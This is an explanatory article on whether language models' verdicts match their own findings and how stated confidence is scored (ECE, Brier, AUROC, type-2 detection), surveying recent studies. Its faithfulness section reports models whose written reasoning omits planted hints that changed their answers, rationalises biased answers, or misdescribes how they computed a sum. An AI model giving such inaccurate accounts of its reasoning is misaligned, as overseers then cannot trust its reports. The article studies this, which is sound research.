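# Whether a language model's confidence and verdicts match the correctness of its own findings

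## What does it mean for a verdict to track a model's findings?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly check work as well as produce it. They review code, grade answers, look for gaps in proofs and report on tasks they have just finished. Their output usually contains specific claims, or *findings*, such as a defect in line 12 or a gap in step 3 of a proof. It then ends with a *verdict*, a summary judgement such as accept or reject, a score, or "task complete". Many prompts also ask for a *stated confidence*, the model's probability or rating of how likely it is to be right. There is no guarantee that the verdict sums up the findings or that the confidence reflects how sound they are, though readers tend to assume both.

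Suppose a developer asks a model to review a short function that should return the average of a list of payments, skip entries marked as missing, and return 0 for an empty list. The model lists three defects. Line 4 divides by zero when the list is empty. Line 6 leaves missing entries out of the sum but still counts them, so the average is too low. Line 7 drops the cents. The model then gives the verdict "meets the requirement" with 95% confidence.

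The example is invented, but real models do this too. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models "Does the code meet the requirement?", and some answers were YES followed by an explanation that found fault with the code. This mismatch matters because automated pipelines can merge or block a change based on the verdict or the confidence alone, without anyone reading the findings.

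### Four questions about one output

There are four separate things to ask about the payments review:

- Are the findings true? (Does the function really fail in these three ways?)
- Is the verdict true? (Does the function meet the requirement?)
- Does the verdict follow from the findings, whether or not either is true? This property is *verdict–findings consistency*.
- Does the stated confidence match how often the model is right?

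Running the code against good tests shows whether the findings and the verdict are true. A reader can judge whether the verdict follows from the findings using only the text and an *aggregation rule*, which is a rule for getting from findings to a verdict, such as "reject if any finding breaks the requirement". The answer depends on the rule and on what the findings are. If the three findings had been complaints about variable names, "meets the requirement" would have been a reasonable conclusion.

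A single review cannot show whether 95% was the right number. If the function turns out to be defective, the verdict was wrong, but a reviewer who is right 95% of the time is still wrong once in twenty. Testing the number requires collecting many verdicts given with 95% confidence and counting how many were right. The agreement between stated confidence and the share of correct verdicts is called *calibration*, and there are several formulas for scoring it.

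Below are six possible reviews of a payments function. The reviewer must reject the function if it breaches the requirement in any way. Any of the six reviews could end with the same stated confidence of 95%.

| The function | Findings in the review | Verdict | Findings true? | Verdict true? | Verdict follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the three defects | The three defects | Meets | Yes | No | No |
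| Has the three defects | The three defects | Does not meet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is correct | Three invented defects | Meets | No | Yes | No |
| Is correct | Three invented defects | Does not meet | No | No | Yes |
| Only drops the cents | Two invented defects, no mention of cents | Does not meet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only drops the cents | "Handles empty lists correctly"; no defects listed | Meets | Yes | No | Yes |

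An output can therefore be consistent but wrong, or inconsistent but correct in its verdict. If a review lists breaches of the requirement and accepts the code anyway, a reader can tell without running the code that the review contains an error, because either the verdict is wrong or none of the listed breaches is real. A review whose findings are all true and whose verdict follows from them can still be wrong, because it may have missed a defect that should have changed the verdict.

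Real outputs fall into several of these rows. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 models review small modules of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each model returned a verdict, a confidence and a short reason. In one case, Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, gave the verdict "correct" and then explained that the specification required an XNOR logic gate, that the code implemented an XOR gate, and that the implementation was buggy. In another case, a model rejected a correct module because it misapplied a rule about bit widths, so its verdict matched its finding but both were wrong. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but the defect they cited was legal syntax, and neither mentioned the reset. Gemma 4 reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and judged 78.9% of them correctly.

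*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) provides older evidence that these properties can be only loosely related. It scored explanations on *factuality* (whether the explanation is true to the text the model was reading) and *consistency* (whether the explanation entails the answer). In one test, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, answered simple made-up puzzles about who knows whom and then explained its answers. It got 54.8% of the answers right. Of its explanations, 95.2% entailed the answer, but only 51.6% were factual. Factuality matched correctness in 89.6% of cases (a factual explanation with a right answer, or a nonfactual one with a wrong answer), while consistency matched correctness in only 57.2%. In that experiment, whether an explanation supported its answer was therefore a poor guide to whether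 the answer was right. These numbers should not be assumed to hold for current models, though Mahmud's cases suggest that the properties still don't always occur together.

### Whose findings, and the early work

The findings and the verdict are the model's whether it or someone else wrote the payments function, and the same four questions apply. Authorship changes how much of the output is *self-assessment*, meaning a model's judgement of its own output. If a colleague wrote the function, "meets the requirement" is a judgement of someone else's work, and only the 95% is self-assessment, because it is about the model's own verdict. If the model wrote the function, the verdict is self-assessment too.

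Authorship may still affect the verdict. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) observed that models tend to find their own samples more plausible. Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade reviewers' explanations without showing who had written each one, and both graded explanations from their own model family more favourably. But a model may not be able to recognise its own text. In Kadavath and colleagues' set-up, models had no way to tell their own words from those supplied by a third party.

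That 2022 study, from the AI company Anthropic, is an early landmark in research on self-assessment. Models with up to 52 billion parameters proposed answers to trivia, arithmetic, coding and other problems. The researchers then asked the model whether a proposed answer was true or false and measured the probability it assigned to "true". This probability comes from the model's output distribution, so it differs from a confidence level the model states in writing. The probabilities tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. They were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples and less so without them, and most measures improved with model size.

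*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether three models' reasoning contradicted their answers. The models were given short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun and asked who "he" or "she" was. On WinoBias, a set of such sentences that tests for gender stereotypes, the paper classed about 30% of GPT-3.5's outputs as self-contradictory. GPT-4 was poor at spotting these cases, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 52.2%, against 66.7% for human annotators.

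The definition behind the 30% mixes truth with consistency. Liu and colleagues counted an output as self-contradictory if correct reasoning led to a wrong answer, if wrong reasoning led to a correct answer, or if the reasoning contradicted itself. But wrong reasoning can support a correct answer. In one of their examples, the model reasons that "she" must be the analyst because the analyst is the one who needed to make a deposit. That reasoning is circular, but the answer follows from it. In a larger sample of 353 GPT-3.5 outputs on sentences that run against the stereotype, they counted 129 as self-contradictory. Roughly 72% of those paired flawed reasoning with a correct answer, so the rate seems to measure mainly bad reasoning. Jin and Chen test truth and consistency separately. In one check, they ask GPT-4o only whether the explanation supports the verdict and instruct it not to judge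 the code. In another, they compare the explanation with the known bug.

### Consistency and faithfulness

A review is *faithful* if its findings are what produced its verdict. A review can have true findings, a true verdict and a sound link between them without being faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call written reasoning faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. It need not record every internal computation.

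In one case from their paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is valid and gives the right sum, but the description left out the lookup.

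Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, distinguishes consistency from faithfulness by how each is detected. A transcript is consistent if a reader can trace a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer, whether or not either is correct. A consistent transcript can hedge or weigh several options before settling, and it can end a page of reasoning with a one-letter answer if the letter matches the conclusion. All of this is visible in the text, so an evaluator can check old transcripts in bulk, and Santano has built a scanner to do this. Faithfulness is a claim about causes, so to test it an experimenter has to change something and see what happens.

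The usual change is a planted hint. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and asks again with a hint towards a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer moves to C, the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions the professor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models that write out long reasoning before they answer), using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

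In the payments example, the planted hint could be a comment that the lead engineer has already approved the function. Suppose the model lists three defects and rejects the code without the comment, but lists none and accepts the code with it. Each verdict is consistent with the findings in the same review, so only a comparison of the two runs would reveal that the comment mattered.

Something similar happens without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, arguing that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually said no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for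 places on different continents. Each argument supports its own answer, so checking either transcript alone for consistency would not reveal a problem. The researchers interpret such pairs as rationalisation of a bias towards one answer. They acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts the model recalls, although some of their further tests point towards rationalisation.

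Checking whether a verdict is consistent with its findings takes little effort. If a review lists three breaches and accepts the code, the findings do not support the verdict, whether the cause is confusion or some hidden influence. Passing the check does not show that the findings are true or that they led to the verdict, so Santano treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trusting written reasoning.

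Hint tests have limits. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that always mentions the hint may still leave out other factors or include steps that made no difference. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text compresses what the model computed. They sampled many explanations for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it came close to 90% for one small model, Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in black squares next to an option. This is decent evidence that an omission can have more than one cause, but it is less reassuring for users, who normally see only one explanation.

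Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, go further and argue that tests which edit the input and compare outputs don't examine the model's inner workings, so they measure only whether its outputs agree with one another. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if a change to the input changes the output, the model's reasoning process does depend on that input. Both points seem right, but they apply to different conclusions. In the payments review, a planted approval could establish that the approval moved the verdict, but not whether the three listed defects had any part in it.

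## How is a stated confidence scored?

Scoring a stated confidence requires the number the model wrote for each case and a label for whether the model was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already provide both. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports they checked for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scoring formulas are short, and most of the difficulty comes from how researchers ask for the number and decide what counts as right.

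### Ways of asking for the number

The simplest way to get a stated confidence is to ask for it along with the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100 on each of 200 multiple-choice questions. It scores a refusal as a random answer given with 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would favor models that refuse mainly on hard questions.

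Researchers can also take an answer the model has already given and ask for its confidence in that answer in a separate call. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) showed models a question with their own earlier answer and asked them to estimate, without solving the problem again, how likely the answer was to be correct. Kale also asked for an estimate before the model had tried the problem. On maths questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's early estimates were no better than chance at separating the problems it would get right from those it would get wrong, and its later estimates were much better. On logic puzzles, the early estimates were, if anything, better than the later ones. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the position of an estimate determines what information it can reflect, so an estimate written before the answer can reflect only the question.

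A model can state a confidence for each finding in a review. This works best if each finding is a single, checkable claim that makes sense on its own, which is how *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a claim. "Line 4 divides by zero when the list is empty" is one such claim, whereas "Lines 4 and 7 are both wrong" combines two, and only one of them might be true. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tried this format on 20 short biographies of five claims each. The model's mean confidence was 91.9% on claims that Wikipedia supported and 83.0% on those it contradicted, although there were only five of the latter.

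The remaining option is one figure for the whole output, like the 95% on the payments review. The prompt then has to specify whether the figure is the chance that the verdict is right, that every listed finding is right, or that the review has missed nothing, because these probabilities can differ widely.

Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt and the scale. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 about the same fixed answers again, using reworded prompts with the same meaning, and the stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found much larger differences when they measured confidence in three ways in five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five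 labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely correlated (between −0.07 and 0.25). In the answer-or-pass version, a right answer added 1 point, a wrong one subtracted 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

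### Four scores for twenty findings

Suppose a model reviews some code and lists twenty findings. It gives ten of them 95% confidence, and seven of those are right. It gives the other ten 60% confidence, and five of those are right. Overall, twelve of the twenty findings (60%) are right.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) groups the findings into bins by confidence. It takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of right findings in each bin, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

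ECE = Σ (findings in bin ÷ all findings) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The gap is 0.25 in the 95% bin and 0.10 in the 60% bin, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.175. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report a signed gap, which is mean confidence minus the share right. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If eight of the 60% findings had been right, the model would be overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and the ECE would be 0.225. With all twenty findings in one bin, the two errors would mostly cancel and the ECE would be 0.025.

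*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) shows that ECE can also be low when a few very confident findings are wrong. Among 1,000 findings, one wrong finding at 99.99% confidence adds at most 0.001 to the ECE. The paper's alternative, the calibrated size ratio, is the sum of 1 ÷ (1 − confidence) over the wrong findings, divided by the total number of findings. Calibrated confidences should give a ratio of about 1. The single mistake at 99.99% would add 10 to the ratio, and the twenty findings above have a ratio of about 3.6.

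**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right finding and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. At 95% confidence, a right finding scores 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The score for the example is therefore (7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36) ÷ 20 = 0.266. The Brier score reflects both calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right findings from wrong ones. A poor score alone doesn't show which of the two is poor. Even perfect calibration usually gives a score above zero. For example, someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time will average 0.1875.

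**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties:

AUROC = P(right finding higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Twelve right and eight wrong findings make 96 pairs of one right and one wrong finding. The right finding has the higher confidence in 7 × 5 = 35 pairs, and the two tie in 7 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 46. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (35 + 23) ÷ 96 = 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) raised the AUROC of DeepSeek R1-32B's stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80 by having the model reason for a few hundred tokens before answering.

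AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences, not on how high they are. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who states 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. That person gets a perfect AUROC of 1, even though the 99% is badly misleading if taken literally.

**The risk–coverage curve** is for a user who will act only on findings above some confidence threshold. For each threshold t:

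coverage(t) = findings with confidence of at least t ÷ all findings

risk(t) = wrong findings with confidence of at least t ÷ findings with confidence of at least t

With a threshold of 95%, the user keeps half the findings, and 30% of those are wrong. If the user keeps every finding, this error rate, called the risk, is 40%. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage (the share of findings kept). When findings have the same confidence, the area depends on their order in the file, so Meyer and colleagues average it over every possible ordering of the ties. This gives an area of 0.333 for the example, compared with 0.40 for confidences that carry no information. Like AUROC, the area does not measure calibration. It also falls when a model makes fewer mistakes, even if the model's confidence carries no information.

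### Why one score is not enough

Suppose the model had written 60% next to every finding. Exactly 60% of the findings are right, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The table also includes a third version, in which the model keeps its original two groups but states the actual accuracy of each.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Risk in the top ten |
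|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on ten findings, 60% on ten | 0.175 | 0.266 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 60% on all twenty | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 40% on average |
| 70% on ten findings, 50% on ten | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 | 30% |

The model that always says 60% scores better than the original on both ECE and the Brier score, even though it doesn't help a developer choose which findings to check. In a standard decomposition, the Brier score equals *reliability* (squared calibration error) minus *resolution* (how far each group's accuracy is from overall accuracy) plus *uncertainty* (a term fixed by overall accuracy). For the original confidences, this is 0.036 − 0.010 + 0.240. Separating the findings into two groups lowered the score by 0.010, but overconfidence raised it by 0.036.

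This also happens with real models. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence labels, converted to calibrated probabilities, with the level of agreement among ten sampled answers. The labels had the lower ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The probabilities from the labels were close to the overall accuracy, much like those of the model that always gives 60%. A study therefore needs to report calibration and discrimination separately, because a model can have a low ECE whether or not its confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones.

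Models that express confidence identically can have different ECEs because their accuracy differs. If two models state 100% on every question and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing models on the questions that both got right or both got wrong. It reports that calibration rankings often flipped after controlling for accuracy.

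### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is *proper* if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score has this property. Suppose a model believes that a finding has a chance q of being right and reports p. Its expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The stated confidence does not affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. If a model assigns a claim a 70% probability, its expected loss under that probability is 0.21 when it states 70% and 0.2725 when it states 95%.

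Some plausible rules don't work this way. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, without the square, the same model could lower its expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by exaggerating its confidence from 70% to 100%. ECE isn't proper either, because a model can bring it to zero by always stating its overall accuracy, regardless of its actual confidence in each finding.

Under a proper score, the best strategy is to report one's true confidence, but a model may not follow that strategy, especially if its training never used the score. The Brier score also penalises truthful reports of mistaken beliefs, such as when a model sincerely reports 95% confidence in findings that are right 70% of the time.

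### Type-2 signal detection

Psychologists have long studied the same problem in people. They call the original judgement the type-1 task and the judgement of one's own correctness the type-2 task. *Type-2 signal detection* measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. For any confidence threshold, the hit rate is the share of right answers above it and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it. At a threshold of 95%, the twenty findings have a hit rate of 7/12 and a false-alarm rate of 3/8. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the type-2 curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

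A general preference for high or low ratings does not affect that area, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes this as a key advantage. But *HMeta-d* notes that the area depends on how well the person does the original task. Someone who can barely tell two options apart has little evidence to base a confidence rating on.

Servajean and Servajean recommend a measure called meta-d′. In a task with two options, d′ measures how well someone tells the options apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the person gave. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, the ratings use all the available information. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, the ratio was below 1 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on all three tasks.

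This measure could suit accept-or-reject verdicts, but calculating d′ requires a choice between two options, which free-form findings don't have. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) makes this objection for open-ended questions and instead measures the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that is removed by knowing the model's confidence.

### Traps in practice

Stated confidences can cluster at the top of the scale. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical confidences were 90 or higher. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found 97.7% of Gemma 3 4B's confidences at the ceiling, with an AUROC of 0.554. When nearly every case has the same number, no later adjustment can recover which ones the model was less sure of. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore treats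 such data as invalid and screens for it before measuring calibration. A histogram of the stated confidences is a quick first check.

**Bins with few cases.** With only ten findings in each bin, a gap between confidence and accuracy can arise by chance. If a model's 95% findings were right 95% of the time, seven or fewer out of ten would be right only about 1% of the time, so the example contains some evidence of overconfidence in that bin. In the 60% bin, five or fewer out of ten would be right about 37% of the time at a true rate of 60%, so that gap could easily be luck. ECE counts both gaps in full. Because it uses absolute values, chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling, and small samples tend to make calibration look worse than it is. Some researchers choose bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of cases; *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence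 in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this method. It avoids nearly empty bins but cannot make up for a small sample.

When a model is confident in a correct answer that the answer key marks wrong, it looks overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error on 100 trivia questions and found that exact matching had rejected answers such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Correcting the grading and removing one disputed question raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy from 86% to 90.9%. In the biography test, they overturned 15 of the 20 "contradicted" labels that another model had assigned.

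Such scoring errors can change a conclusion. Cacioli originally reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, as measured by token probabilities rather than stated confidence. But the automatic scorer had marked 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's as wrong, mostly because it failed on longer sentences that contained the right answer. With corrected labels, the inverse ranking, which had been perfect, weakened on one dataset and disappeared on the other.

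*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that even random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, and that more data does not fix this. If right and wrong answers are equally common and 10% of labels are flipped, a true AUROC of 0.90 will be measured as about 0.82. Errors that correlate with the confidence measure are worse, because they can favour one method over another. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) traces such errors to answer length, which influenced both some of the confidence measures and some of the automatic graders.

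A finding can be partly right, as when a review names the correct line but describes the wrong consequence. Suppose two of the three wrong findings at 95% are like this. Counting them as right cuts the ECE from 0.175 to 0.075 and raises the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.74, with no change in the model's output. Giving them half credit puts the ECE at 0.125, but the confidence is then treated as a forecast of average credit rather than of the chance of being right. AUROC needs yes-or-no labels, so graded marks also require a cut-off. Kale used 0.5 for answers marked between 0 and 1. Santilli and colleagues list earlier studies with cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0, and found that for some graders the choice of cut-off strongly affected agreement with human judges.

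Splitting compound findings into single claims removes some of these cases, but it also changes the number of claims to score. However the labels are assigned, scores for individual findings cover only what the review mentions, so a reviewer who reports one obvious defect with 99% confidence and overlooks five others can still get an excellent Brier score.

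## Do the confidences that models state track correctness?

The confidences that models state track correctness to some extent. On short factual questions, several recent models state clearly higher confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On harder questions, and when grading other people's work, many models state a confidence of 80% or more almost every time. Recent studies disagree about how serious this is, largely because they used different questions, prompts and answer keys.

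### Short questions

ConfidenceBench, released in July 2026, has 200 questions, 50 of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, multi-step calculations, requests for an exact word from a well-known book, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put each question to 15 models three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, which would score 0.1875. The worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

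The researchers stress that the best-calibrated model was Claude Opus 4.6 (76.0% right), not the most accurate one, Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.7% right). But the two models' Brier scores match to three decimal places, and both scores varied between runs by more than the gap between them, so their order means little. It is more useful to compare each model with a version of itself that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence. That version would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182 for Opus and 0.143 for Gemini. Opus beat its figure by 0.079 and Gemini by 0.040, so Opus's confidence was the better guide to which of its answers were right. The difference is clearer between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were both right about 69% of the time but had Brier scores of 0.145 and 0.213 respectively.

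Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence even though they guessed right more often than that.

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on easier material, 100 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and had them state a confidence with each answer. After the researchers corrected the grading, the AUROC was high for both models, at 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. But the models made only nine and eight mistakes respectively, so a few different errors could have changed these figures noticeably.

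Stated confidence also depended on how the question was asked. When a second call asked about the same fixed answers, DeepSeek's mean confidence was 77.6%, well below its accuracy of 90.9%. Paraphrasing that second prompt, or asking for the chance of being wrong, moved stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. These two changes lowered Sonnet's AUROC from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909 respectively, while the paraphrase raised DeepSeek's from 0.920 to 0.944. Rewording the prompt therefore preserved most of the ranking but moved some answers across the 80% threshold.

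### Agreement among samples as an alternative

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answer recurs. Meyer and colleagues did this with three extra answers per question. Agreement among the answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below the AUROC of stated confidence. Averaging agreement with stated confidence brought no reliable improvement.

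Three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties. The more serious problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the wrong answer, so no threshold on agreement would have caught these errors. One named the wrong boxer, and another was about the origin of the ambulance.

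This seems to conflict with Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, who found that agreement among ten samples had a better Brier score than confidence labels. But they tested small models whose stated confidences clustered near the top of the scale, and ten samples give a finer measure of agreement than three. Measuring agreement may be worth the extra sampling mainly when a model's stated confidences hardly vary. Seventeen errors from two models are too few to settle the matter.

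### Does more reasoning help?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings. On TriviaQA, for example, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct were right about equally often (72.7% and 71.8%), but their ECEs were 0.042 and 0.129. Their AUROCs were much closer (0.782 and 0.769), so in this case reasoning mostly lowered the confidence to a more accurate level. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at different points and asked the models for their confidence, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on. It got worse when they removed the parts where the model explored alternatives or backtracked.

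In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported mixed effects of reasoning on calibration, although they concluded that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and on average more effort improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose much more. Confidence in wrong answers also increased with effort. One plausible explanation is that when a model never learned a fact, longer reasoning can only produce more arguments for a guess.

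The two studies are compatible because Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5's results on ConfidenceBench fit both. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high effort. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a worse result from Lacombe and colleagues, who found that larger reasoning budgets sharply reduced accuracy while confidence stayed high.

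Mei and colleagues also tested what they call introspection, in which a new session is given the first session's reasoning and asked how likely the answer is to be right. In one example, a model answered with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra in 1961, but the right year was 1969. A new session told to look for flaws in the reasoning gave the answer 20% confidence. Prompts that asked for flaws reduced the average ECE, while a neutral prompt slightly increased it. Introspection improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

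The study reports expected calibration error (ECE) but no measure of discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Some of the gain may therefore come from lower confidence on all answers, which would improve the ECE of any overconfident model on a hard test. On StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate, the most critical prompt made the ECE slightly worse, which is consistent with this explanation.

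### Low accuracy and high confidence

Across five benchmarks, Mei and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose as accuracy fell, with correlations ranging from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, liken this pattern to the psychological finding that people with little skill tend to overestimate themselves. In their test of four models, Kimi K2 was right 23.3% of the time with a mean confidence of 95.7%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 75.4% of the time with a mean confidence of 86.0%.

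The Kimi figure is doubtful because the scoring program probably misread many of the model's answers. Kimi scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where random guessing among four endings would score 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher than Haiku's. It was right 80.9% of the time, while its average stated confidence was 99.5%.

The general pattern also follows from how the ECE is calculated. If a model states the same high confidence on every test, its calibration error grows as its accuracy falls, even if it is no worse at judging its own abilities.

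The two models that led ConfidenceBench were much worse calibrated on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. In Scale AI's February 2026 results, which are based on stated confidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 45.9% of the time with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34.4% of the time with an error of 46%. Their ECEs on ConfidenceBench were 8.6% and 6.9%. Scale AI uses a root-mean-square formula that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, but this probably explains at most a small part of the difference. A good calibration score on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another, especially a harder one.

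### The newest models on longer tasks

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's confidence on problems near the limit of its ability. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (a branch of mathematics) that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each one. They later excluded 13 because someone had already solved the problem or the statement was defective. The model's mean forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%.

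The forecasts were still somewhat useful for choosing which problems to try first. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. It reduced the one conjecture it had rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it never proved.

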